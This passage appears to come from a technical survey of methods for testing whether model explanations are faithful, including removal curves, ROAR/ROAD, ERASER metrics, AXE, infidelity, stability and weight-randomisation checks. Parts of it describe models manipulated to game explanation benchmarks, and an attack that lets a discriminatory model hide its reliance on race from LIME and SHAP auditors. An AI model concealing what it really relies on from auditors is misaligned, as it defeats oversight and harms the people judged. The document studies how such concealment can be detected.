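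*Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) used a judge of this sort to compare its own explanation method with others. The judge could give up to 4 points out of 10 for citing the evidence that the model "likely" used and up to 4 for a plausible mechanism. The paper's method had the highest average faithfulness score, 0.71, and the runner-up had 0.59. As a check on the scoring, five language models rated 100 explanations, and their ratings agreed closely. People gave similar scores in a small, informal study. This agreement suggests that the judges share a standard, but they could still be judging whether an explanation is plausible rather than whether it is faithful.

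One example suggests that judges may mark down a faithful explanation because it describes bad reasoning. The prompt stated that the capital of Chad had just been renamed Canberra, and asked whether the capital was called Canberra. The model answered "No". Language models gave an explanation that appealed to real-world geography 2.15 out of 10, and people gave it 3.30, because it ignored what the prompt said. But a model that answers "No" may well have ignored the prompt too, in which case the explanation was faithful.

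*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) compared language models' ratings of explanations with an exact check. Three models rated the correctness of explanations of why a request had been denied, and they gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. The ratings barely distinguished faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. Given one of each, a judge would rate the faithful one higher about 55% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The judges did much better when asked whether changing exactly the facts named in the explanation would get the request approved. One of them ranked a valid explanation above an invalid one 97% of the time. Like forward simulation, this question requires a prediction that can turn out wrong. The paper warns, though, that only the exact check can show which judges are good enough to answer it.

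A convincing explanation can also sway a judge's view of the answer itself. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) varied only the explanations attached to the candidate answers and found that the judgments changed. Asking the judge to explain its scores doesn't solve this problem. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) reviews studies in which written reasons brought the scores closer to human ones, but notes that none of them checked whether the reasons were faithful to how the judge had scored.

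A language model is more useful as a simulator than as a rater. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, the simulator receives an input, the explained model's output and the explanation, then predicts what that model will do in new situations. The faithfulness score is the share of correct predictions. This avoids the objection to ratings, but the simulator may be able to predict many of the answers from its own knowledge of the task. The score is evidence about the explanation only to the extent that the simulator does worse without it.

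## Tests that remove the features an explanation calls important

A removal test needs no judge, human or automatic. The experimenter only has to run the model repeatedly:

1. Rank the features of the input by their scores.
2. Delete the top 1%, usually by painting over pixels or taking out words.
3. Run the model on what remains and record the probability of the original label.
4. Delete the next 1%, then the next, and plot the probability against the share deleted.
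5. Repeat the whole procedure with the features in random order.

In the stamped photograph of the harvester, if a map ranks the yellow square first, deleting features in that order should make the probability of "tench" drop almost at once. If the map highlights the hay instead, the probability should stay high until the deletions reach the square. Deleting in random order provides a baseline, which is needed because every curve falls eventually, once too little of the picture remains to classify. A ranking is therefore informative only if its curve falls faster than the random one.

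### From pixel flipping to deletion and insertion curves

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) used an early version of this test, called pixel flipping, to check a new attribution method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. The method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer, keeping the total the same. The test images were handwritten digits in which nearly every pixel was either black (1) or white (−1), so flipping a pixel meant multiplying it by −1. The score for the correct digit fell sharply when the researchers first flipped the pixels with the highest LRP scores, but very slowly when they started with pixels whose LRP scores were near zero.

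They also flipped only background pixels with high relevance scores, and the classifier's score again fell fast. Flipping the top-scoring pixels of a 3 turned it into an 8, because the blank space on the left distinguishes the two digits. A reference explanation that covered only the ink would have penalised LRP for highlighting that space.

Photographs are harder, since a colour has no opposite. Bach and colleagues remark that a grey box may hide a flower but won't hide a grey road or the fur of a koala. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, overwrote squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours instead, most relevant square first. They summarised each curve as the average fall from the starting score:

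$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ deletions, $L$ is the number of deletions, and the angle brackets mean an average over all images. If a score of 0.9 falls to 0.5 and then to 0.3, the result for that image is (0 + 0.4 + 0.6)/3, or 0.33. The name stands for "area over the perturbation curve", and a larger area is better.

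Samek and colleagues deleted 100 squares, 15.7% of each picture, in 5,040 pictures from each of three collections. LRP, which some of them had helped to develop, had the largest area on all three. With the same classifier, the input gradient did worse than random order on SUN397, a collection of scenes, but better than random on MIT Places, at least for the first deletions. They suggest that the SUN397 pictures lay outside the range of the classifier's training data, which came from MIT Places. They also think the gradient measures something slightly different, namely which small changes would make the picture more or less typical of its class.

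Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, tested explanations by both removing and restoring pixels in order of importance. Their deletion score is the area under the curve of the class probability as pixels are replaced with a constant colour, so a lower score is better. Their insertion score is measured the same way as the original pixels are restored to a blurred copy, so a higher score is better. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) interprets a deletion score of 0.27 for a picture of an albatross as meaning that about 27% of the pixels must be removed before the classifier no longer recognises the bird at all. That would be exact if the probability stayed at 1 and then dropped straight to 0, but a gradual decline can produce the same area.

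*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that compact maps do better on deletion because they concentrate on the pixels that lower the score fastest, while spread-out maps do better on insertion because they include secondary evidence. The paper favors deletion because the first steps of deletion stay close to a real picture, whereas insertion starts from an artificial one. The paper's own method does best on deletion, but the argument about starting points is still reasonable.

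### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For text, many researchers use two measures from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues for models that give rationales, the snippets of an input that support the output. Let $m(x)$ be the probability of the predicted label for the full text $x$, and let $r$ be the rationale:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

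Suppose a model gives a review a 0.95 probability of being negative. The probability falls to 0.40 when the rationale is removed and to 0.90 when only the rationale is kept. Comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55, and sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. High comprehensiveness is good. Low sufficiency is also good, despite the name, because it means the probability fell little when the rest of the review was removed.

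The same rationale can score well on one measure and badly on the other. For the review "Terrible food, awful service" and the program for which either word is enough, the rationale "terrible" scores 0 on both measures, which is ideal for sufficiency and the worst result for comprehensiveness here. If the program requires both words, the same rationale scores 1 on both, which is the worst result for sufficiency and ideal for comprehensiveness. A rationale with both words gets the ideal score on both measures under either program, but so does the entire review. The scores therefore mean little unless the rationales being compared are equally long.

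Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) faced this problem in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, where they compared scored words with scored pairs of phrases. The top pair may contain many words, so they matched the number of words that each method removed and added a random baseline of the same size. They also redefined the measures to count how often the predicted label changes or stays the same. With two labels, a fall in the predicted label's probability from 0.95 to 0.40 counts as a change, but a fall to 0.55 does not. Higher sufficiency is better under their definition but not under all others, so anyone comparing papers has to check which definition each one uses.

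### Unfamiliar inputs

The out-of-distribution objection applies to every test described so far. A falling curve looks the same whether the model has lost something it relied on or is reacting erratically to an image with parts removed.

Petsiuk and colleagues represented missing pixels differently in their insertion and deletion tests. For insertion, they started from a blurred canvas, because restoring pixels to a blank one creates sharp edges that can affect the classifier's output. If the first pixels restored happen to form an oval, for example, the classifier may output "balloon". For deletion, they replaced pixels with a constant colour, because a good classifier can often guess the content of a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

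These artefacts may not cancel out when two explanations are tested on the same model. Grad-CAM's maps are soft blobs, so deleting their brightest parts leaves a few large gaps, while deleting the brightest parts of an input gradient map can leave small holes across the whole picture. If the model reacts differently to the two kinds of damage, the comparison partly reflects that difference. Random deletion of single pixels also makes small holes, so it is a poor baseline for Grad-CAM.

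Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, measured how much the replacement matters. They scored three methods on handwritten digits, first replacing the deleted pixels with uniform noise and then blurring them. Lower scores are better:

| Method | Noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Input gradient | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

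LRP went from last to first even though the model and explanations stayed the same. Both replacements are common in the literature, so a researcher could report either without raising suspicion. Some replacements are plainly bad, such as black pixels in pictures that already have a black background, but most are harder to rule out.

The researchers then tried 18 combinations of replacement, number of pixels removed per step, and score normalisation, looking for the one that most favoured a chosen method. On a set of small chest X-rays, they could make any of the three methods rank first. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the input gradient stayed first whichever method they tried to favour, although in one case its lead was under 1%. Removal scores therefore aren't arbitrary, but a lead under a single setting is weak evidence.

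Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods under every reasonable setting and averaging the ranks, which makes it hard to favor a method by choosing a convenient setting. Averaging doesn't remove the out-of-distribution problem, because if every setting produces strange pictures, the average ranks still depend on them. They also warn that someone still has to decide which settings are reasonable.

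### Retraining on the altered data

If the problem is that the model has never seen images with pixels removed, one solution is to train it on such images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) did this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, using a procedure called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They computed an attribution for every training and test image, replaced a chosen share of the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, trained a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measured its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better attribution.

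The results showed why explanations need to be compared with a random ranking of pixels. A new network trained on ImageNet pictures with a random 90% of their pixels removed still reached about 64% accuracy, compared with about 77% for one trained on intact pictures, because neighbouring pixels are so alike that a tenth of them carry most of the information. The input gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random rankings and often did worse. Only two methods clearly did better. Both computed many attributions from noisy copies of the picture, then one averaged their squares and the other took their variance.

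ROAR tests a retrained network, not the one whose predictions the gradients explained, so a poor score doesn't show that gradients are useless as explanations. Suppose the original classifier recognised harvesters by their wheels and ignored the hay. An attribution that highlighted the wheels would be faithful. But if we delete the wheels from every picture and retrain, the new classifier can learn to use the hay and still be accurate. The faithful attribution would then get a poor ROAR score.

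A fall in accuracy is easier to interpret because it shows that the deleted pixels carried information that the remaining ones could not replace. But this only describes the data. Retraining cannot detect when a network ignores informative pixels or relies on pixels that others could have replaced.

The pattern of deletions can also reveal the class to the new network, because it depends on the explanation, which depends on the picture and its predicted class. If the deletions remove the wheels of every harvester, they leave round gaps, and the new network can learn that round gaps mean "harvester". Its accuracy then stays high even though the wheels are gone. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) showed that the shape of the deleted areas can reveal the class in this way, and that this can distort the ranking of methods.

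A variant that needs less computation trains one network from the start on both intact inputs and inputs with features removed, so that the network is used to missing features. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) recommended this kind of training in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. The test then uses the same network that the explanations describe. This approach suits a developer who is about to train a model, but it does not help someone who has to check a model already in use.

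### Filling the gaps more gently

Rong and colleagues kept the original network and changed what replaces the deleted pixels. Their procedure, ROAD ("remove and debias"), replaces each one with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. Since some neighbours are missing too, the program solves for all the missing values together. The filled region blends into the picture, so the network has more trouble detecting the gap and its shape. In their experiments, the ranking of methods from deleting the most important pixels first agreed more closely than before with the ranking from deleting the least important first. Because ROAD doesn't retrain the network, it also took about 99% less computing time than ROAR.

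However, a gentle replacement can fail to remove anything, as Petsiuk and colleagues found with blurring. Suppose a map highlights half of the yellow square on the stamped photograph. If ROAD deletes those pixels, it fills them in from their neighbours, many of which are yellow. The square may largely reappear, and the model would still output "tench". Painting the half black would certainly remove the yellow but add a black shape the model has never seen. No filling avoids this trade-off completely, because a more plausible picture is more likely to restore the evidence the test was meant to remove.

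### Raising the scores without changing the explanations

Out-of-distribution inputs also make it possible to game these tests. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, greatly raised a model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing its predictions or explanations on normal test inputs. They exploited the differences between ordinary text, an extracted rationale and the text left behind, which allow a model to recognize each one and treat it differently.

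Suppose a developer alters the model in the earlier example so that it still gives a probability of 0.95 for the full review, but also gives 0.95 for any isolated rationale and 0 for any leftover text. Comprehensiveness rises from 0.55 to 0.95 and sufficiency improves from 0.05 to 0, but people who use the model on ordinary reviews get the same answers and highlighted words as before.

This trick is most damaging when people use the scores to compare different models, which is one of the purposes of *ERASER*. If they are comparing explanations of a single fixed model, no one can tune the model to favour their own explanation. But the trick also shows a problem with honest comparisons. Two models that behave identically on every normal input can get very different scores, so part of the score must come from how a model responds to inputs it would never receive in use.

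### Judging a masking method by masking

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the deletion and insertion tests in the same paper as RISE, an explanation method. RISE makes thousands of copies of a picture, covers random parts of each, and scores each pixel by the model's average output on the copies where that pixel is visible. Petsiuk and colleagues tested RISE's maps by covering parts of the picture too, which is circular in the same way as testing LIME or occlusion like this.

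Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, make the worry about circularity precise. Many measures take altered copies $z$ of an input $x$, use the attribution $I$ to predict the output for each copy, and compare that with the model's actual output $f(z)$. Any such measure defines its own winner, which is whatever attribution makes the error $\ell$ smallest:

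$$I^*(x) = \arg\min_{I} \sum_{z} \ell\bigl(f(z),\; f(x) + I \cdot (z - x)\bigr)$$

If the error is squared and the copies differ from the original by Gaussian noise, the explanation with the lowest error is a form of LIME. As the noise approaches zero, that explanation becomes the gradient. If the copies instead replace features with their average values, with suitable weights, the best explanation is SHAP. On this argument, the choice of measure determines which explanation method scores best.

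The argument is weaker for deletion curves, which use only the ranking of features and delete them cumulatively. In Petsiuk and colleagues' comparison on one network, RISE had the best deletion score (0.108) and occlusion had the worst (0.142). LIME scored 0.122, and Grad-CAM, which doesn't mask the input, scored 0.123. Occlusion also came last on insertion. So an explanation computed by masking doesn't necessarily score well on a masking test.

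It is also fair for a method to compute what the test measures. Covering parts of a picture is a sensible way to find out how a model responds when they are covered. But it is a mistake to treat outscoring other methods on this test as evidence that a method is more faithful in every sense, including about what the model does with intact pictures.

### Scoring explanations on unaltered data

Rawal and colleagues want a test that never runs the model on an artificial input. They propose three principles for judging attributions:

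- The best explanation may differ from one input to another.
- It may differ from one model to another.
- The score of an explanation should not change when the model's behaviour changes only on inputs unlike the data.

Removal tests violate the last of these. The researchers' alternative, AXE (ground-truth agnostic explanation evaluation), replaces deletion with a prediction task. It covers models that sort the rows of a table into two classes, such as patients with and without diabetes. For each row, AXE takes the $n$ features that the explanation ranks highest, ignoring the sign of their scores. Using only those features, it finds the $k$ most similar rows in the data set and predicts this row's output from the model's outputs for them. The AXE score is the share of rows for which the prediction matches the model's output. If those features separate one output from the other, the similar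 rows should mostly share the row's output.

The paper illustrates this with a model that outputs 1 whenever the first of two features is positive and ignores the second. The data form four clusters, centred at (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). If an explanation for the point (2, 2) ranks the first feature highest, the neighbours come from the two clusters on the right, where every output is 1, and the explanation scores about 1. If it ranks the second feature highest, the neighbours come from the two clusters at the top, where half the outputs are 0, and it scores about 0.5.

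A perturbation test that adds small random amounts to the top feature can't distinguish the two explanations, because the point is so far from the boundary that a small change to either feature leaves the output at 1. Changes large enough to reveal the difference put many of the altered points between the clusters, where there are no real data.

For the diabetes patient whose four explanations disagreed, AXE gives SHAP a score of 1.0, integrated gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the input gradient 0.4, using the top four features and five neighbours. This identifies the features most useful for predicting the model's output. But SHAP and LIME disagreed on whether the patient's body mass index counted for or against diabetes, and AXE can't settle that because it discards the signs.

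The main experiment used an attack that Slack, Hilgard and colleagues published in 2019. The attack alters a discriminatory model so that the model still decides by race or gender on real data but uses a harmless "foil" feature on the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP create, so those methods identify the foil as important. Rawal and colleagues applied the attack to ten models of credit risk and crime, then wrote explanations by hand that named either the protected feature or some other feature as the most important. A good measure should rate the explanations that name the protected feature as more faithful.

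AXE scored the right explanations above those naming a foil for all ten models, giving the right ones at least 0.955 and the others at most 0.765. Two measures based on perturbation did much worse. The first, under which changing the top feature should change the output a lot, failed on three models. The second, under which changing the unimportant features should change the output only a little, failed on seven. The count for the first measure understates its problems, because a pass required the protected feature to beat only the foils. On one of the models where it passed, the right explanations scored 0.006 and those naming unrelated features scored 0.067. A shorter 2026 paper by Rawal and colleagues repeats these numbers, so it is not a second test.

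AXE's perfect record is not very surprising, because AXE uses the model only for its outputs on real data, and the attack leaves those outputs almost unchanged. The trick with rationales and leftover text would fail against AXE for the same reason. This resistance is an advantage for an auditor who suspects deliberate concealment.

The same design has a serious weakness. If the second feature in the four-cluster example were an exact copy of the first, the model would still ignore it, but an explanation that named it would score as well as the right one, because the copy predicts the outputs equally well. Similarly, a lender could rely on race while an explanation named a neighbourhood that almost perfectly predicts race, and AXE would score that explanation almost as highly as the correct one. The experiment did not test this harder case, because its foils predicted the models' outputs much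 less well than the protected features did. Changing one feature while holding the other fixed would show which one the model uses, but it would also create the kind of artificial input that AXE is designed to avoid.

For the same reason, AXE cannot fully satisfy the principle that explanations should depend on the model. If two models give the same outputs on every row but one uses the original feature and the other uses the copy, any given explanation gets the same score for both models. Rawal and colleagues want explanations to reveal such differences, but their test can't check whether an explanation does so.

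Other weaknesses come from the use of neighbours. If a model approves 95% of applicants, the neighbours will mostly be approved applicants whichever feature the program uses, so even an explanation that names an irrelevant feature can score about 0.95. If the output depends on two features only in combination, as in XOR, neither may predict it alone, and a test of the top feature then can't distinguish a relevant feature from an irrelevant one. A backdoor trigger that never appears in the data set can't affect the score.

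## Tests that measure how explanations respond to small changes

A removal test mostly checks the order in which an explanation ranks the features. An attribution also gives each feature a score, and researchers can test those scores by changing the input and comparing each change in the output with the change predicted from the scores. They can also make a tiny change to the input and rerun the explanation method to see whether the explanation stays the same. Papers use "sensitivity" for what either test measures, so high sensitivity is good in some papers and bad in others. Sundararajan and colleagues use the word for a third property, which requires a feature to get a non-zero score if it is the only difference between an input and the baseline and their outputs differ.

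### Whether the scores predict changes in the output

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, defined a property called sensitivity-n. An attribution has it if, for every set $S$ of $n$ features, the scores in the set add up to the drop in output that removing the set causes:

$$\sum_{i \in S} a_i = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus S})$$

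Here $s$ is the model's output, $a_i$ is the score of feature $i$, and $x_{\setminus S}$ is the input with the features in $S$ set to zero. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, turned the same idea into an average error, which they called infidelity:

$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(I^\top a - (s(x) - s(x - I))\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

The list $I$ gives the amount subtracted from each feature. Infidelity is averaged over whatever mix of changes the experimenter chooses, and lower values are better.

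That choice can decide which explanation does better on the test. Suppose a model multiplies two numbers, so $s(x) = x_1 x_2$, and the input is (1, 1). The output is 1, and setting either or both numbers to zero lowers it to 0. One explanation gives each number a score of 1, and another gives each 0.5.

| Removed | Actual drop | Drop predicted by (1, 1) | Squared error | Drop predicted by (0.5, 0.5) | Squared error |
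|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first number | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| second number | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| both numbers | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the experimenter removes only one number at a time, the scores of 1 have no error and the scores of 0.5 have a mean squared error of 0.25. If all three removals count equally, the scores of 0.5 do better, with an error of 1/6 compared with 1/3 for the scores of 1. As with the two-word program, no pair of scores can predict all three drops. Infidelity was one of the three measures Shanklin and colleagues compared, along with comprehensiveness and sufficiency, when they proved that published measures can contradict each other.

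Ancona and colleagues proved that the five methods they compared have sensitivity-n for every $n$ only if the model behaves linearly. For other models, they measured how close each method came. For each of 1,000 inputs, they drew 100 random sets of $n$ features and computed the correlation between the summed scores and the actual drops, then averaged the correlations. Occlusion did best for small sets, as expected, because it removes one feature at a time, but its correlation fell steadily as the sets grew. Integrated gradients was better at capturing the joint effect of many features. All the methods did equally well on a shallow network that classified film reviews almost by adding up the effects of separate words. Correlation does not depend on the overall size of the scores, so an attribution with scores ten times too large would do just as well on this test, although it would score worse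 on infidelity.

Which attribution has the lowest infidelity depends on the mix of changes, as with the measures that Rawal and colleagues criticise. Yeh and colleagues showed that if each change removes one feature, the attribution with the lowest infidelity is essentially occlusion. They also designed an attribution for the removal of square patches and tested it on that same kind of change. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, its infidelity was 2.27, compared with 5.78 for SHAP and about 14 to 16 for the gradient-based methods. When they switched to the changes that SHAP is built around, SHAP had the lowest infidelity. Low infidelity is therefore good evidence that an attribution predicts the effects of the chosen changes, but weak evidence about any others.

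The researchers also ran an experiment in which they knew roughly what the models relied on. Each image had a photograph of a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. One classifier was 90% accurate with only the photograph and 50% with only the caption. The other was 98% accurate with only the caption and 50% with only the photograph. Sixteen people used explanations to judge which half each classifier relied on. They were right 88% of the time with the attribution that minimised infidelity, and between 47% and 53% of the time with three gradient-based methods, which is no better than guessing. But the researchers computed the infidelity-minimising attribution by removing one half of the image at a time, which is the same comparison that people had to make. An investigator who didn't already suspect the caption would not have that advantage.

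### Small changes to important words

Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, used "sensitivity" for a test that leaves every word in place. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. The test takes the words that an explanation ranks highest and looks for the smallest change $\delta$ to their embeddings that flips the prediction:

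$$\epsilon = \min \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad f(e(x) + \delta) \neq y$$

Here $e(x)$ holds the embeddings, $f$ gives the predicted label, $y$ is the original label, and $\delta$ is zero for all other words. If the words in the explanation matter most to the model's prediction, a small change to their embeddings should be enough to change the label. Finding the exact minimum is impractical, so Yin and colleagues approximated it with an adversarial attack, which searches step by step for a change that alters the predicted label.

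A sensitivity test can favour different words from a removal test. Suppose a model calls a review positive even though it contains the word "hate". Deleting "hate" may barely affect the prediction, but making its embedding more negative may flip it. An explanation that marks "hate" can therefore do well on sensitivity and badly on comprehensiveness.

The altered embeddings need not match any real word, so the test can still give the model unfamiliar inputs, but it seems to disturb the model less than deletion does. Yin and colleagues tried both tests on a parser, a program that works out which words in a sentence depend on which others. The parser's output had a similarity of about 0.95 to the original after small changes to the embeddings, compared with about 0.8 after deletions.

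### Whether similar inputs get similar explanations

The other group of tests measures the stability of the explanation itself. Yeh and colleagues defined maximum sensitivity as the largest change in the attribution within a distance $r$ of the input:

$$\text{SENS}_{\max}(x) = \max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|a(y) - a(x)\|$$

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divided the change by the distance between the inputs, which gives a local version of what mathematicians call a Lipschitz constant:

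$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\|y - x\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|a(y) - a(x)\|}{\|y - x\|}$$

Lower values mean greater stability on both measures. The ratio can grow without limit if an attribution jumps, because the same jump over a shorter distance gives a larger ratio. Maximum sensitivity stays finite as long as the scores do.

For each of 100 handwritten digits, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for the nearby input where the explanation was least stable. Small changes to the input considerably altered the explanations from every method, and LIME's most of all. Because LIME and SHAP are slow, they tried only 40 nearby inputs for those two methods and 200 for the others, so the results may understate how unstable LIME and SHAP are. In a photograph of a bull mastiff, a nearly invisible change moved the probability of the correct label from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but produced a very different gradient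 map. For data made up of categories, where tiny numerical changes make no sense, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared each case with its real neighbours in the test set.

For text, Yin and colleagues replaced words with synonyms and searched for the replacement that most changed the explanation's ranking of the words while keeping the model's score within a set tolerance. They measured stability as the correlation between the old and new rankings. This measure relies on the prediction assumption that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs when it gives them similar outputs.

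They compared nine attribution methods on two kinds of language model and three sets of texts. These are some of the results for BERT, a widely used language model, on Yelp reviews:

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) | Stability (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.511 | 1.260 | 0.002 |
| Occlusion | 0.480 | 1.135 | 0.662 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.417 | 1.350 | 0.793 |
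| Input gradient | 0.273 | 1.034 | 0.798 |
| VaPGD | 0.285 | 1.022 | 0.832 |
| Random scores | 0.166 | 1.641 | −0.254 |

LIME has the best comprehensiveness, but replacing a few words with synonyms can make it produce a ranking unrelated to the original. VaPGD, proposed by Yin and colleagues, leads on the other two measures. It changes the word embeddings in several small steps to lower the model's score, then ranks words by how far their embeddings moved. The sensitivity test uses the same kind of attack, so some of VaPGD's success on that test comes from this similarity. Its lead over the plain gradient is also small.

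### Why a stable explanation can be unfaithful

Yeh and colleagues point out that an explanation that never changes is perfectly stable. For example, a map that highlighted the centre of every photograph would have a maximum sensitivity of zero for any model.

A faithful explanation may also have to change abruptly. Suppose a model outputs the larger of two numbers. For the input (1.00, 0.99), a tiny change to the first number changes the output, but a tiny change to the second doesn't. For (0.99, 1.00), the reverse is true. The output is 1 in both cases, but the input gradient correctly switches from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which gives a Lipschitz ratio of 100. An explanation that always assigned 0.5 to each number would have a ratio of 0, the best possible.

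Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raise the same problem for a classifier that relies on background noise in some pictures but not in others. They think the right explanation depends on its purpose. A developer debugging the classifier probably needs to see the noise, but someone who wants to learn about what the pictures show may be better off without it. That is reasonable, but leaving out the noise makes the explanation less faithful, because the classifier did rely on it.

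There is some direct evidence that a method's explanations can be accurate without being stable. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared explanation methods on models simple enough that each feature's contribution could be calculated. LIME was the least stable method but gave the most accurate explanations.

Stability also depends on the model. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proved a limit for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an input, and for a variant of LIME:

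$$L = \frac{G}{2\sigma}$$

$G$ is the size of the model's largest gradient, $\sigma$ is the amount of noise, and $L$ is the fastest rate at which the explanation can change. A model with gradients twice as large has a limit twice as high. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, proved related guarantees for SHAP and RISE that also depend on how smooth the model is. If one model's explanations are less stable than another's, the cause may therefore be the model rather than the explanation method, as Yin and colleagues acknowledge about their own stability scores.

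The limit also falls as the noise increases, so a researcher can improve stability simply by averaging over a wider range of inputs. This can also reduce infidelity. When Yeh and colleagues applied SmoothGrad to the gradient on handwritten digits, maximum sensitivity fell from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity fell from 4.12 to 1.84. Some of the original variation had evidently been noise rather than information about the model. On CIFAR-10, smoothing the gradient lowered infidelity but left maximum sensitivity at 1.15. Yeh and colleagues recommend lowering sensitivity only when infidelity doesn't rise, so an explanation that never changes is acceptable only if it also predicts the model's behaviour.

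### Adding a constant to every image

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested explanations with a change that does not affect the model's predictions. One network read handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. For a second network, they subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the constants in the first layer to cancel the shift. The two networks had the same weights and gave the same output for every digit, so the researchers argued that the networks' explanations should match.

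An example with a single pixel shows how a method can fail. Suppose the first network computes $2x$ and the pixel is 0.5, so the output is 1. After the shift, the pixel is −0.5 and the second network computes $2x + 2$, so its output is also 1. The gradient is 2 for both networks. But a method that multiplies the gradient by the pixel value gives 1 for the first network and −1 for the second.

The input gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for the two networks, while gradient times input and LRP did not. Integrated gradients gave identical maps when the baseline was a black image, but not when it was zero. Kindermans and colleagues then chose a shift that made the gradient-times-input map of a digit look like a hand-drawn cat. The cat also appeared in the maps from LRP and from integrated gradients with either baseline.

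Integrated gradients fails this test when both networks use a baseline of zero, because zero represents black in the first network and white in the second, so the two maps compare the digit with different things. If the experimenter shifts the baseline along with the images, the difference between image and baseline stays the same, and so does the attribution. The test is still a useful warning, because software often uses zero as the baseline without anyone checking what it represents in the data. But passing the test is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a map that never changes would also pass.

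### Randomising the weights or the labels

An explanation should change if the model changes enough. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input. After each step they drew the saliency map again and compared it with the original. If the map for an image of a harvester still outlines the harvester when every weight is random, the map is weak evidence of what the network had learned.

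Input gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the weights did. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM maps stayed almost the same even when all the network's weights were random. They also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model.

In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks on them to more than 95% training accuracy. The networks could do this only by memorising the labels, and their accuracy on new images was no better than chance. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as evidence for the label, and someone who saw only that map could easily take it for a sensible explanation.

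The results for integrated gradients are harder to interpret because they depend on whether the comparison includes the signs of the scores. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the top layers, the correlation between old and new scores dropped almost to zero. When they ignored the signs, the correlation stayed high, and people could still make out the bird in the picture. Yeh and colleagues found the same pattern after randomising only the last layer of another network. The correlation was 0.18 with the signs and 0.61 without them. *A Note about* (2018) objected that the method's apparent insensitivity came from how Adebayo and colleagues had compared the maps. The objection is reasonable for anyone who uses the signed scores, but many displays show only the sizes of the scores, and their readers could miss the difference between a trained network and a random one.

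Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, also dispute the verdict on guided backpropagation. When a handwritten digit is the only thing in an image, a method that responds correctly to the model may still produce matching maps for an untrained network and a trained one, because both maps highlight the digit. Yona and Greenfeld therefore put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to label the pair by the espresso alone. In their examples, guided backpropagation and the input gradient highlighted both photographs for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one.

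These examples show that guided backpropagation does respond to training when the task requires the network to ignore part of the picture. They do not make its maps of ordinary photographs more informative, since a network with random weights can still produce much the same maps. Yona and Greenfeld also worry that the check is too easy to pass once researchers choose the task carefully. A method that used the network's weights to generate random scores would produce meaningless maps but pass every time, because new weights would give new scores.

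Researchers still use the weight-randomisation check and sometimes overstate what it shows. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that its image classifier's maps changed greatly when the weights were randomised, and took this as a sign that the maps highlight what the model sees, although the result shows only that the maps depend on the weights.

### Whether the explanation changes when the prediction does

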